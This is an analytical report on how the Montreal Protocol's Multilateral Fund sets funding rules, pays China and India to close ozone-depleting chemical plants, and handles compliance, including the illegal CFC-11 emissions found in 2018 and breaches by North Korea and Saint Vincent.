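Many factories gave up CFCs by switching to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage the ozone layer, but much less. The Fund had paid for many of these conversions. In September 2007 the parties brought forward the deadlines for phasing out HCFCs, and the Committee had to decide whether to pay for the same factories to convert again.

Donors could argue that they had already paid for one conversion and that everyone had known HCFCs were temporary. Recipients could answer that the Committee itself had approved the switch to HCFCs and that the parties had then changed the deadline. A country also had to reduce its total HCFC use, regardless of who had paid for the first conversion of its factories.

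The other dispute was over the cut-off date. Factories built after that date cannot claim money for converting. Without one, a company could build a plant that uses the old chemical and then ask the Fund to pay for replacing it. If the date were very early, the Fund would refuse factories that companies had built in good faith, even though the country's deadline still applied to the chemicals they used. A later date shifted costs from recipients to donors. The options before the Committee ranged from 2000 to 2010.

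The Committee settled both questions in April 2010, after about two and a half years. It set the cut-off at 21 September 2007, the day the parties had agreed on the earlier deadlines. It would pay in full for a second conversion if the country showed that it needed the project to meet its targets up to 2020, or that the project was among its cheapest options. For other second conversions, it would cover only installation, trials and training.

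Both answers are compromises between the two groups' interests, and either side could defend the date at home because nobody who built an HCFC plant after it could claim surprise. The rules also allowed grants up to 25 per cent above the ceiling for alternatives that contribute little to global warming. In a briefing for the Committee's 69th meeting, the Environmental Investigation Agency credited this bonus with many climate-friendly conversions but said it had been too small to keep some factories from switching to HFCs. Those factories would soon need money for a third conversion.

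### Eight years of talks on HFCs

In October 2016, in Kigali, the parties added HFCs to the treaty and gave the Committee two years to write the funding guidelines. Talks began in 2017, and members agreed on most of the guidelines in December 2024, more than eight years after the amendment. They settled another important piece in May 2025.

The two questions that had divided the parties over HCFCs caused less trouble this time, because they had dealt with both in the decision that accompanied the amendment. Factories qualify if they existed by 1 January 2020, or by 1 January 2024 in countries with the later set of deadlines. Companies that switched from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs can claim on the same terms as companies converting for the first time, even if the Fund paid for the earlier switch.

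These terms are much better for recipients than those of 2010. The HCFC cut-off was the day the new deadlines were agreed, whereas the earlier of the two HFC cut-offs came more than three years after the amendment. The order of negotiations probably explains part of the difference. In 2007 recipients accepted new deadlines before negotiating the funding rules, so a failure to agree on funding would have left them bound by the deadlines without money to meet them. In 2016 they negotiated funding while they could still refuse the deadlines.

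What remained for the Committee was mostly a matter of amounts. Its report to the parties gives the results and not who argued for what, so the positions have to be inferred from the terms. Some clearly suit recipients:

- Each country chooses which HFCs, industries and technologies to tackle first.
- Small manufacturers get more per kilogram. A maker of shop freezers that uses 15 tonnes of HFCs a year can claim up to $326,700, compared with $247,500 under the ordinary ceiling.
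- If a company switches to a milder HFC with the Fund's help because nothing better exists, it can apply again later if its country needs the project to meet the final target.

Other rules protect donors. A company that a multinational owns even in part cannot claim the higher rate for small manufacturers, even if the multinational is from a recipient country. The Fund pays nothing for HFCs that a country may keep using under an exemption for very hot climates. A country that receives money for its first plan must promise to cut its consumption by at least 10 per cent without asking for more money.

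In May 2025, members settled one part of the cost rules, the "starting point", which limits how much of a country's HFC use the Fund will ever pay to remove. If the starting point is 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and approved projects cover 4 million, the country can seek money for the remaining 6 million. A generous formula therefore lets a large recipient seek much more money. The Committee agreed on the method but will revisit the level at its last meeting of 2029.

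Some funding continued during the long negotiation. In 2023 the Committee agreed on set amounts for countries that use HFCs only to repair and refill equipment, from $135,000 for the smallest users to $360,000, and it approved some national plans before the guidelines for factories were complete. Manufacturers had more reason to complain, because most recipients had to freeze their HFC consumption from 2024 and the ceilings on what a factory could claim came only at the end of that year.

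In November 2025 the Committee's chair, Alessandro Guiliano Peru, told the parties that the negotiation on funding levels had concluded (*Presentation of the work of the Executive Committee*, 2025). The rules are now in use. At its June 2026 meeting, the Committee approved new or continuing HFC plans in 12 countries and asked for ideas on how later plans could change cooling markets permanently (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). It will review the amounts for repair and refilling in 2028.

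### Grants or loans

Another dispute, over loans, shows more clearly what recipients can do with their votes. The treaty lets the Fund pay "on a grant or concessional basis", so it could have lent money cheaply instead of giving it away. In 1995 the parties asked the Committee to start using such loans by the end of 1996, to the extent that there was need and demand for them.

The Committee never did so on any scale. Kelly recounts that the Bank analysed past experience with loans and proposed a framework, and that Japan and UNEP sponsored a workshop on the subject in 2002. Debate at the Committee's April 2003 meeting only hardened the divide between developed and developing countries. Kelly thought it highly unlikely that they would ever agree.

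Grants remained the rule because the Committee was already making them, so recipients only had to withhold agreement to a change. If donors had held most of the votes, they could have replaced at least some grants with loans. The 1995 request also made it easier for recipients to refuse loans, because a country that wanted grants could say that it had no demand for loans. Still, recipients got the result they wanted even though donors provided the money.

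Loans returned in a different form in 2026, when the Committee approved two revolving funds for energy-efficient cooling, one of $21.9 million for Thailand and one of $22.3 million that Colombia, Ghana and Jordan will share. Repayments finance further loans, and after eight years the principal goes back to the Multilateral Fund. Recipients gave up nothing by agreeing, because these loans supplement the grants for compliance.

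### What the evaluators found

The parties and several donors have commissioned outside reviews of the Fund. COWIconsult, a Danish firm, carried out the first in 1995. According to Kelly, it found that the Committee's review of projects had imposed discipline, kept the Fund from paying ineligible costs and so made its money go further. It also compared projects in three industries and found no significant difference in cost-effectiveness between the World Bank, UNDP and UNIDO. The parties drew up a list of 21 improvements from the firm's report, and the Committee had wholly or partly completed 11 of them by 1998. Participants told Kelly's team that the firm's ties to the agencies had made it hard to examine them critically.

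Kelly's own study has a similar weakness, since the Bank had received about 40 per cent of the Fund's money, although the Bank's evaluation department reports to its board, not its managers. Her team watched the April 2003 meeting and interviewed delegates, agency staff and others. From this, she judged that equal representation and decisions by consensus had created an unprecedented model of cooperation. She did not compare the Fund with a similar one controlled by donors.

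ICF Consulting's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004) looked more closely at how the Committee worked. The consultants interviewed participants, studied a varied set of recipient countries and used their own judgement to grade 23 areas from one to five. They found that members received enough information to decide on projects, but that many of the criteria were in past decisions, which newcomers struggled to learn. They thought the Committee might be spending too much meeting time on delayed projects. They proposed a short guide for new members, more authority for the Secretariat to deal with delays, and a trial year with only two meetings. The Multilateral Fund's *Past Executive Committee Meetings* shows that the Committee now normally meets twice a year.

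ICF reviewed the Fund again in 2012 and concluded, in a passage quoted by MOPAN, that the model "works exceptionally well" and could serve other environmental treaties. MOPAN was nearly as positive, crediting the Fund with rules that parties "with very different priorities" had managed to negotiate and revise. It criticised slow projects, onerous reporting and documents that outsiders could hardly follow, with more than 60 for a single meeting. Decisions were also centralised, since a country could make small changes to an approved plan and report them afterwards but needed the Committee's consent for large ones.

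MOPAN's team read 64 documents and held 27 interviews, all with staff of the Secretariat or the agencies. Recipient governments took part only through a survey, which 36 of 87 people answered. Most of the government officials who answered came from donor countries. The praise for the Fund has been consistent over many years, but much of it comes from people who run the Fund or pay for it.

### Do equal votes cause the delays?

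Critics of parity can point to the HFC guidelines, which took four times as long as the parties had allowed. Either group can hold up a whole package over one number. Critics can also point to how much detail the Committee asks for. If donors and recipients do not trust each other to apply a general rule, each has a reason to inspect every project.

Equal votes made a long negotiation possible, but they cannot by themselves explain why the HFC talks took three times as long as the HCFC talks. The Committee agreed the HCFC rules in two and a half years under the same voting system. The HFC talks covered more uses of the chemicals and ran alongside a long discussion of energy efficiency, and the pandemic disrupted the Committee's meetings. The HFC rules were also less urgent, because most recipients do not have to make their first actual cut until 2029.

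The accusation of micromanagement is even weaker. Much of the checking is necessary because the Fund pays only incremental costs, so someone has to establish what a new compressor costs and who owns the factory. A board controlled by donors would probably check at least as much, because donors save money when it finds an ineligible item. A Committee with equal votes can also agree to check less, as it did with fixed amounts for small users of HFCs.

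Defenders of parity reply that slow negotiation produces rules that both sides follow. The best evidence is that costing has remained strict. Recipients could have used their votes to block strict ceilings, but evaluators found that the Fund refuses ineligible costs and takes back unspent money. Perhaps recipients accept these limits because they helped to write them.

Another explanation is that, until the next replenishment, every dollar the Committee overpays to one country's factory is a dollar that other recipients cannot claim. Recipients would therefore have a reason to watch each other's projects even if they held only three of the fourteen seats. But a smaller share of seats would not have given them the power to keep grants from turning into loans, or to insist on payment for a second conversion when donors would rather not pay. The generous HFC terms are harder to credit to the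 Committee's voting rule, because recipients won the most valuable of them in 2016 from the full Meeting of the Parties, which needed their consent to the amendment.

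## Paying China and India to stop producing ozone-depleting chemicals

The Fund has come closest to paying for restraint in its agreements with China and India. In 1999 the Committee agreed to pay both countries to stop making CFCs altogether. When the Fund helps a refrigerator factory, by contrast, it pays for new equipment and the factory goes on making refrigerators.

UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) records both agreements. The Committee approved $150 million for China in March and $82 million for India in November, each spread over ten years. IISD (2013), a research institute, reported a third agreement in April 2013, under which the Committee would provide up to $385 million to end China's production of HCFCs. According to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013), China also promised to retire idle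 plants, which their owners could otherwise have restarted once prices rose.

| Agreement | Maximum payment | What the country closes |
|---|---|---|
| China, March 1999 | $150 million | All CFC production capacity |
| India, November 1999 | $82 million | All CFC production and "eventually" HCFC production capacity |
| China, April 2013 | $385 million | All HCFC production by 2030, including idle capacity |

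China became the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1996, when developed countries shut their plants. India was the second-largest producer of CFCs. With India's agreement in place, 71 per cent of CFC production in developing and formerly communist countries was due to end, according to *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, an article on the environmental news site edie. By the end of 2009, production closures had removed about 94,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. This was more than any other category in the Multilateral Fund's accounts.

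China and India had already agreed to end CFC production by 2010. The money bought yearly limits on production before that deadline and made it more likely that they would meet it. A 2007 UN statement, reposted by the Global Policy Forum, announced that China had closed its CFC plants ahead of schedule. The World Bank (2014), which ran the project, said the closure contributed directly to global compliance.

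The same caution applies to the climate figures for the 2013 HCFC agreement. China's government said the agreement would prevent emissions equal to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would put the payment at about five cents a tonne. The treaty already required China to phase out HCFCs, so only part of that reduction can be credited to the payment, but the payment would be cheap even if it accounted for only a hundredth. Work began quickly, and the first closures reduced production capacity by 88,000 tonnes, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014).

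### How the contract works

India's CFC producers received compensation, in instalments through the World Bank, for keeping to yearly ceilings that their government had agreed with the Committee. *India to get $82 million to phase out cfc's* (ACHR News, 2000) reported that India's government described $82 million as the total it could get from the Fund for ending production.

In 2010 the Multilateral Fund adopted a standard agreement that sets out how such a contract works. The Committee wrote it for countries reducing their consumption of HCFCs, not for producers, but it has the same yearly limits, instalments and fixed total.

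1. The country accepts a maximum for each year, which may be stricter than the treaty's.
2. The agency that runs the project commissions an independent check of whether the country kept to it.
3. At least 60 days before the Committee meets, the country must have met its limits, reported on its work and submitted a plan for the next stage. It must also have spent more than a fifth of the previous instalment.
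4. The Committee then releases the next instalment.
5. If the country misses a limit, it loses its right to payment on schedule. The Committee may resume payments after the country has caught up, and may deduct a fixed sum for every tonne of the shortfall.
6. The country may not ask the Fund for more money for the consumption that the agreement covers.

Suppose a country is allowed to consume 500 tonnes in a year but consumes 520. If its agreement sets the deduction at $5,000 for each excess tonne, the Committee can withhold $100,000. If the next instalment is $2 million, a delay in paying it may hurt the country more than the deduction.

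The Committee has discretion over penalties and discusses each breach before deciding what to do. The agency that hires the verifier also earns fees from the project, so it has some interest in a clean result. Each year the Committee has checks done in only a fifth of the countries that consume 360 tonnes of HCFCs or less. For China's HCFC consumption, UNEP also lists the condition that the government confirm it has an enforceable system of licences and quotas.

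The strength of the threat changes over the life of a contract. Let *R* be the money still to come, *q* the chance that someone detects a breach, and *G* what the country gains from the breach. The prospect of losing the money deters a breach only if

*qR* > *G*

India's payment schedule shows how *R* shrinks. *To fix the hole*, a 2000 article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, lists $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. India therefore had $48 million to lose at the start of 2002, $6 million before the last instalment and nothing after it. Paying more of the money later would have kept more at stake, but the producers would have had to cover their closing costs themselves for longer.

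The agreements could be revised. In 2009 the parties asked the Committee to consider letting China and India make pharmaceutical-grade CFCs, which some inhalers still needed, and the Committee changed both agreements the following April.

### How India's price fell from $250 million to $82 million

At first India's government sought money from the Fund only for companies that used the chemicals. CFC producers resented having to give up their product without the same help. The Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that the environment ministry had decided in principle to include producers in its request. SRF, the company that had sent observers to London in 1990, was among those that stood to gain.

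India asked for $250 million, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. Donors offered no more than $59 million, even after India reduced its demand to $101 million. The two sides settled on $82 million after four years of argument, according to Down To Earth.

The magazine places the final bargain in Beijing, where the Committee met in late November 1999. UNEP dates the consensus to 1 October, almost eight weeks earlier, so India's environment minister probably travelled to Beijing to see the Committee approve an amount that was already settled. In July, the size of the grant was still an open item on the Committee's agenda, according to Business Standard's *Montreal meet on CFC begins tomorrow* (1999).

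The World Bank's outside estimate did not settle the price, since India accepted less than half of it. The final price was much closer to $80 million, the midpoint between the last two positions, than to the Bank's estimate. Audits can still narrow such a dispute by giving both sides the same figures for output and capacity. In 1999 a consulting firm under contract to the Fund's Secretariat audited India's halon plants at the Indian government's request. For HCFCs, the Committee made audits part of the procedure and adopted terms of reference for them in April 2010. A country that was ready to stop producing could request an audit, and it also submitted plant data and a draft closure strategy.

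The Subgroup on the Production Sector, a group of Committee members, did most of the negotiating. In 1999 it consisted of Brazil, China and India for the recipients and Canada, Italy and the United States for the donors. It proposed China's agreement to the full Committee and then concluded a similar one with India. As members, China and India each helped negotiate their own payment and had a say in the other's.

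### What the equal seats added

India could have refused $59 million even without a vote on the Committee, because a closure agreement needs the producer country's consent. Without an agreement, India's plants could have kept running within the treaty's limits until 2010, and donors would have waited up to ten years for reductions they wanted sooner. India would then have had to close the plants without compensation. When both parties lose without a deal, they may well settle near the middle, however many committee seats each has.

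India got a better rate than China, the opposite of what would be expected if market weight alone had set the price. Down To Earth put China's annual output at 50,000 tonnes and India's at 23,000, so China received $3.00 per kilogram of annual production and India about $3.57. At China's rate, India would have received $69 million. Indian commentators at the time saw the result as a gain for their country.

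The comparison favours India less than it seems to. Closing a few large plants can cost less per kilogram than closing several small ones. India's $82 million also covered its HCFC capacity "eventually", while China later negotiated up to $385 million for HCFCs alone. China could expect a large payment because its HCFC industry was the largest in the world, but India appears to have received nothing extra for its HCFC commitment.

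Equal seats probably mattered more for procedure. UNEP records that in the late 1990s the Committee decided to balance its two sub-committees between donors and recipients and to let each group choose its own members. The production subgroup had the same balance in 1999, 2009 and 2010. Donors therefore could not write the audit terms or funding rules for producers by themselves, but they could still take the lead. When the Committee considered a plan for China's solvent industry in 1999, the United States said it would draft the agreement and discuss it with other interested donors before sending it to China.

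The other recipients had mixed interests. The two CFC agreements came to $232 million, more than the $169.4 million that the Committee planned to spend on all countries in 1999, and money for Chinese and Indian chemical companies could not be spent on workshops in Africa. Under the voting rule, four recipients could have blocked either agreement, so parity gave both the donors and the other recipients a veto over the price. Neither group used it, and the plants that China and India could close probably explain what they were paid better than their votes do.

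### CFC-11 in the air

The contracts depended on governments knowing what their industries were producing. In May 2018, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and European universities reported in *Nature* that someone was releasing large amounts of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of the gas since 2006.

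The method does not rely on factory records. Monitoring stations measure how much of the gas is in the air. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years on average before it breaks down, so the amount in the atmosphere should fall at a predictable rate once emissions decline. If *B* is the total amount in the atmosphere and *L* its average lifetime in years, then

yearly emissions = change in *B* over the year + *B*/*L*

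Some emissions are normal, since old foam and refrigerators leak. But from 2013 the concentration fell only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. The scientists estimated that yearly emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, likely because of new production, probably in East Asia. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, describes these events using the published record and her own notes from the treaty's meetings.

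The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought chemical samples online from Chinese suppliers and tested them. It found CFC-11 in a ready-mixed liquid that manufacturers use to make rigid polyurethane foam. The group estimated that this trade had released between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017, which is within the range in the *Nature* paper.

Researchers trace a gas to its source by looking for short rises in its concentration at downwind stations and using weather data to reconstruct the path of the air. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used atmospheric observations to link the increase to eastern China. Yang puts China's share at more than half. It remained unclear whether there were other sources, because few stations covered Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

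The campaigners attribute the cheating to a rise in the price of the legal alternative. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, which many foam makers had adopted instead of CFC-11. HCFC prices went up, and some companies quietly returned to CFC-11. If this explanation is right, phasing out HCFC-141b made it more profitable to use CFC-11 illegally.

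### How China and the Committee responded

The campaigners published their findings just before the parties' working group met in July 2018. Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep supporting the Fund at the current level if production was continuing in recipient countries. Samoa said violations by large producers would waste the efforts of small island states.

China welcomed the discussion but denounced the campaigners' report as baseless. It said it had followed up on all nineteen companies the report named. Nine showed no sign of CFC-11, one was waiting for test results, and nine were still under investigation. China praised the scientists' work but suggested that in future they could tell the country concerned before publishing.

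China's tone had changed by November. Between August and October, its inspectors had visited 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and discovered two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes between them. China told the Meeting of the Parties that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". The parties promised to share all available data on illegal production and use, as Battesti (2018) reported in the trade press, and asked the treaty's expert panels to keep investigating.

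In a second inspection campaign in the summer of 2019, officers carried portable detectors. China also set up a hotline with rewards for informants and began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. It wrote new testing standards, and in 2024 it increased the penalties.

The Committee discussed the matter at its 83rd meeting in 2019. UNEP's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* describes a mild response. Members welcomed China's planned measures and suggested others, including having an outside consultant study what had made illegal production attractive. China promised to report at two later meetings. The chair mentioned no cut in funding, and Yang concludes that China avoided formal blame and a penalty.

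Equal votes for donors and recipients do not explain this leniency. China's HCFC agreements were still running, and the Committee had to approve each instalment. Four donors could have blocked the next one, even if every recipient had voted for it. Donors may have preferred China's cooperation to a quarrel with the country whose HCFC plants they most wanted to close.

Emissions then fell sharply. The treaty's scientific panel found that the ozone layer would recover without substantial delay. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA briefing to OEWG43* (July 2021) reported that CFC-11 was declining again, but that nobody knew how much illegal CFC-11 companies had released or how much remained in foam.

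### Why the payments did not prevent it

The ten-year payment schedule in China's CFC agreement had run out by the time emissions rose, so *R* was zero for CFCs. The instalments for HCFCs depended on limits for HCFCs, not CFCs. The chance of detection, *q*, was also low. China had consolidated legal production into about 50 companies, which inspectors visited often, but foam makers were small and numerous. Officials could detect CFC-11 only by testing the mixed liquid, and they lacked the equipment and procedures to do so because they did not expect anyone to go back to a banned gas.

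The people tempted to break the agreements were also different from those who made them. Governments sign the agreements, and the Fund compensates registered producers. The illegal plants that inspectors found were small and hidden, and their owners had no instalment to lose. Auditing every listed plant does not reveal unlisted ones.

There is some truth in the defence that the closure agreements worked as written. The big plants stayed shut, inspectors found only three illegal sites, and the new emissions were much smaller than the roughly 50,000 tonnes of CFCs that China's industry made each year in the late 1990s. But the inspections never came close to accounting for the gas. If more than half of the 13,000-tonne increase came from China, China's share was over 200 times the 29.9 tonnes reported in 2018. The two figures are not directly comparable, because inspectors see only what is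 in the tanks that day, not what has already left. Even so, several thousand tonnes a year must have come from somewhere, and production was probably higher than emissions because foam holds back part of its gas for years.

Independent measurements exposed emissions that the contract's audits had missed, and those emissions then fell without any recorded deduction from China's grants. Exposure and the government's wish to appear responsible may have been enough. The HCFC money still to come and Japan's warning may also have helped, but we can't tell from the record how much each of these mattered.

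One delegate was alarmed that people outside the treaty's institutions had discovered the breach. The parties later approved $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations, and UNEP records that this work was continuing in 2025. In June 2026, eight years after the *Nature* paper, the Committee agreed to fund pilot stations.

Another discrepancy involves HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas produced by plants that make HCFC-22. Under an earlier UN carbon-trading scheme, companies earned credits for burning HFC-23, and some deliberately made more of it to burn. After that income ended, the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) reported that Chinese emissions of the gas had dropped from 62.5 per cent (presumably of the amount generated) in 2013 to 2.2 per cent in 2016. Yet since 2022 scientists have detected unexpected HFC-23 emissions, and Yang notes that China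 again came under suspicion.

Reported figures for HCFCs are also inconsistent. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), recipients' combined production exceeded their consumption by 19,976 weighted tonnes between 2014 and 2024, enough for 1.7 years of use at the 2025 limit. Exports do not count as consumption, so the surplus should consist of chemicals that went to donor countries or that left one recipient country without appearing in another's import records. Legal trade may explain some of the surplus, but it is impossible to tell how much from the totals governments report.

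## Developing countries' compliance and what explains it

Most evidence about recipients' compliance comes from figures their governments report. The Ozone Secretariat uses these figures to compare each country's yearly consumption with a limit, set as a percentage of the country's baseline (its own earlier consumption). A government can report compliance in good faith while companies on its territory cheat, as the CFC-11 affair showed.

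### Recipients' record against their deadlines

| | Baseline | First limit | Cuts from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Average of 1995–97 | Freeze in July 1999 | 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007, 100% in 2010 |
| HCFCs | Average of 2009–10 | Freeze in 2013 | 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025, 100% in 2030 (with a small allowance for repairs until 2040) |
| HFCs (most recipients) | Average of 2020–22, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, rising to 80% in 2045 |

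A smaller group of recipients, including India, has until 2028 to freeze its HFCs.

By the time the CFC freeze began, the Fund had paid out about $900 million to more than 110 countries, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, still called it an open question whether recipients would go through with the phase-out. They could legally increase their CFC use until the freeze, and higher use in the baseline years raised their cap under it. Donors had shut most of their own plants, which gave the remaining producers more bargaining power. In 1999, Malaysia had said it would delay its phase-out until more money came.

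Her worry that the largest producers might refuse did not come true for CFCs, since China closed its plants before the 2010 deadline. It is harder to establish how many smaller countries missed the freeze or the cuts of 2005, 2007 and 2010. The Fund's accounts record progress in tonnes rather than how many countries met their deadlines, and lists of suspected breaches change as governments correct their figures.

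Recipients have a strong overall record of complying with their HCFC limits. The latest figures in UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) show their combined consumption at 35.9 per cent of the baseline. The limit until the end of 2024 was 65 per cent, so as a group they used little more than half of what the treaty allowed. Among the cases the parties' compliance body considered individually in July 2026, North Korea was the only recipient over its HCFC limits.

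The HFC freeze is the first limit for which there is a usable count of countries over the limit. The campaign group whose tests exposed the CFC-11 trade found that 14 of the 122 countries with enough data were above their baseline (EIA, 2025). Some of the figures were for 2023, a year before the freeze applied, so some of the 14 may not have been in breach. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) states that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets and that recipients' production and consumption have been falling since 2023. The head of the Fund's Secretariat has cautioned that consumption in 2023 and 2024 may not reflect current levels.

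The known breaches are small in volume. In 2024, Mali, Cabo Verde, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines together exceeded their limits by about 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or roughly a thousandth of the world's HFC emissions in 2020.

Many suspected breaches turn out to be mistakes in the figures. Of thirteen earlier cases that the Ozone Secretariat reviewed in July 2026, six had ended with corrected annual data and two with a revised baseline. Zambia, for example, had counted refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients.

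Countries can benefit from correcting their baselines upward, because a higher baseline loosens every later limit. The compliance body therefore asks for invoices, customs records, licences or survey reports. It found Armenia's evidence for a 56 per cent increase insufficient at four meetings in a row. Mali asked for a 273.5 per cent increase, supported only by signed declarations from importers, and the body told it to find better documents. Even that increase would have left Mali's 2024 consumption almost a fifth above the limit. Belize asked to lower its baseline by 67 per cent because its ozone office had converted units wrongly, and the body recommended that the parties agree.

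### How the non-compliance procedure works

In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties adopted a non-compliance procedure and set up the Implementation Committee to examine possible breaches, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Most cases begin when a country's annual figures are over its limit and the Secretariat writes to ask why. If the matter is still unresolved after three months, the Secretariat informs the committee. A government can also report itself, as Israel, a donor, did in 2025 after using 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs against a limit of 1.60.

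The Implementation Committee usually asks the country for a plan of action with yearly targets. It then sends a draft decision to the Meeting of the Parties, which makes the final decision. In November 2025 the parties adopted all nine decisions the committee proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The parties can offer help with data, technology or money, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

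Recipients hold most of the seats on the Implementation Committee, which examines breaches, whereas donors and recipients have equal seats on the Executive Committee. The Implementation Committee has ten members, two from each of the UN's five regional groups. Of the ten that attended in July 2026, seven were recipients and three (Azerbaijan, the Netherlands and Norway) were donors, the same split as at the previous meeting. Members stand aside from their own cases. In July 2026, Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room while the others discussed their missing baseline data.

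Victor (1996) credited the Implementation Committee with a central role in managing individual cases, but at that point recipients had not yet faced the harder test of their CFC freeze. The committee's workload has grown again with the HFC rules. In July 2025 it held its first two-day meeting since 2015 (UNEP 2025).

For over thirty years the parties relied on help and cautions alone. They first suspended a country's rights in November 2025, when they stopped trade in HCFCs with North Korea. North Korea had exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to return to compliance by 2023. It met the limits in its plan in 2020 and 2022 but exceeded them in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and it did not answer many of the Secretariat's letters. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) shows members losing patience after repeated cautions.

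The suspension may have little effect on North Korea. No party had reported selling it HCFCs since 2021, although a few had reported buying small amounts from it in 2025. The government called the suspension wholly unacceptable and said it could not comply because UN sanctions had cut off the technical and financial help it needed. UNEP and UNIDO confirmed that the sanctions had ended their work there. North Korea had warned in 2020 that its plan depended on the Fund. The parties suspended trade even though Article 5(5) acknowledges this kind of dependence.

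### Saint Vincent's breach and return

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state of about 100,000 people, followed the more usual course. In February 2025 it reported that it had consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, exceeding its limit of 25,280. That would be about 32 tonnes of gas if it were all HFC-134a, a common coolant.

The Secretariat wrote to the government in July. The government replied that a volcano had erupted in 2021, just after the pandemic struck, and that the economy had shrunk and then recovered quickly. Consumption in the baseline years was therefore unusually low, and a building boom had since filled new hotels and public buildings with cooling equipment. The government proposed to return to compliance in 2034, which would give owners time to recover what they had spent on the equipment.

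Many members of the Implementation Committee found this too slow, and one suggested 2029. In November 2025 the Meeting of the Parties declared the country in breach and asked for a revised plan.

The government had restricted imports ten months earlier, to a level about 68 per cent below its 2024 consumption. In February 2026 it reported that it had been back within its limit in 2025. But repair businesses were struggling to get enough coolant, so it raised the import quota for 2026. In June 2026 it submitted a new plan to return to compliance by 2027. The target date suggests that it may exceed the limit again in 2026.

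The import restrictions came before the Secretariat's letter, so the procedure did not cause the fall in 2025, though it may well have brought the promised date forward by seven years. The Fund had so far approved money only to prepare the country's HFC plan, which was due to reach the Executive Committee in December 2026. Saint Vincent got back under its limit before it received a grant to carry out the plan, although UNEP, whose compliance advisers the Fund finances, helped throughout.

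### Did the Fund's money raise compliance?

To estimate how much the grants improved compliance, one would ideally compare recipients with similar countries that had the same deadlines but no grants. Such countries are rare because the Fund has helped almost every eligible country. DeSombre relies mainly on the order of events: large developing countries stayed out of the Protocol, the parties created the Fund, and those countries then joined. Tieszen (2010) makes much the same argument in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*. This sequence is good evidence about why countries joined, but it does not show how much the grants increased their compliance afterwards.

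The countries of the former Soviet bloc were mostly poor by the mid-1990s, but the treaty classed most of them with the donors, so they could not claim from the Fund. DeSombre reports that some were still producing CFCs after their deadline, that Russia needed extra time, and that observers traced much of the CFC black market to Russian plants. More recently, Tajikistan exceeded its HFC limit by 8 per cent in 2023, and Kazakhstan has been following a plan to correct an HCFC breach that dates from 2015. These cases support the view that funding helps countries comply. But the comparison with developing countries is rough, because the former Soviet countries also faced earlier deadlines and economic collapse, and other international funds later helped some of them.

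Eight of EIA's 14 countries over their baseline already had an HFC plan that the Executive Committee had approved, and six did not. The Ozone Secretariat counted 91 countries with approved plans in October 2026. If those 91 were all among the 122 and already had their plans when EIA counted, 9 per cent of countries with a plan were over their baseline, compared with 19 per cent of those without.

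That apparently large effect depends on when the plans were approved, since a plan approved in 2025 could not have reduced consumption in 2024. If only 75 of the countries had a plan at the time, the rates would be 11 and 13 per cent. So few countries exceeded the baseline that either gap could be due to chance, or to better-organised governments tending to get their plans approved sooner.

North Korea comes closest to a case where the Fund's money stopped. It missed its targets, which supports the claim that the Fund raised compliance, but the sanctions that cut off the aid also isolated the country in many other ways. Its HCFC production and consumption still fell continuously after 2020, so the loss of aid slowed the phase-out but did not end it.

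The Fund's conditions also improved reporting. In 1994 the parties decided that a country would lose the special terms given to recipients if it failed to report its baseline within a year after its national programme was approved. DeSombre notes that much of this information had been missing until then. Without figures nobody can tell whether a country has kept to its limits, so better reporting may have been as useful as the new equipment.

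### Other reasons why recipients complied

Trade limits probably explain why countries joined the treaty better than they explain why countries complied. Article 4 restricts trade with states outside the treaty, and since every state is now a member, the Secretariat found no trade with non-members in 2024 or 2025. A member in breach keeps its trading rights unless the parties suspend them, which they have done only once. But export markets did put some pressure on manufacturers. Tieszen notes that China could not have sold products containing the chemicals to members.

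Cheap substitutes are a stronger alternative to the Fund as an explanation for compliance. Libya told the Implementation Committee in 2025 that air conditioners without HCFCs were cheaper and dominated sales. At the port of Misurata, units using HCFC-22 made up 0.4 per cent of imports in 2024. Libya's ministries buy the cheapest equipment, so they had little reason to break the rules.

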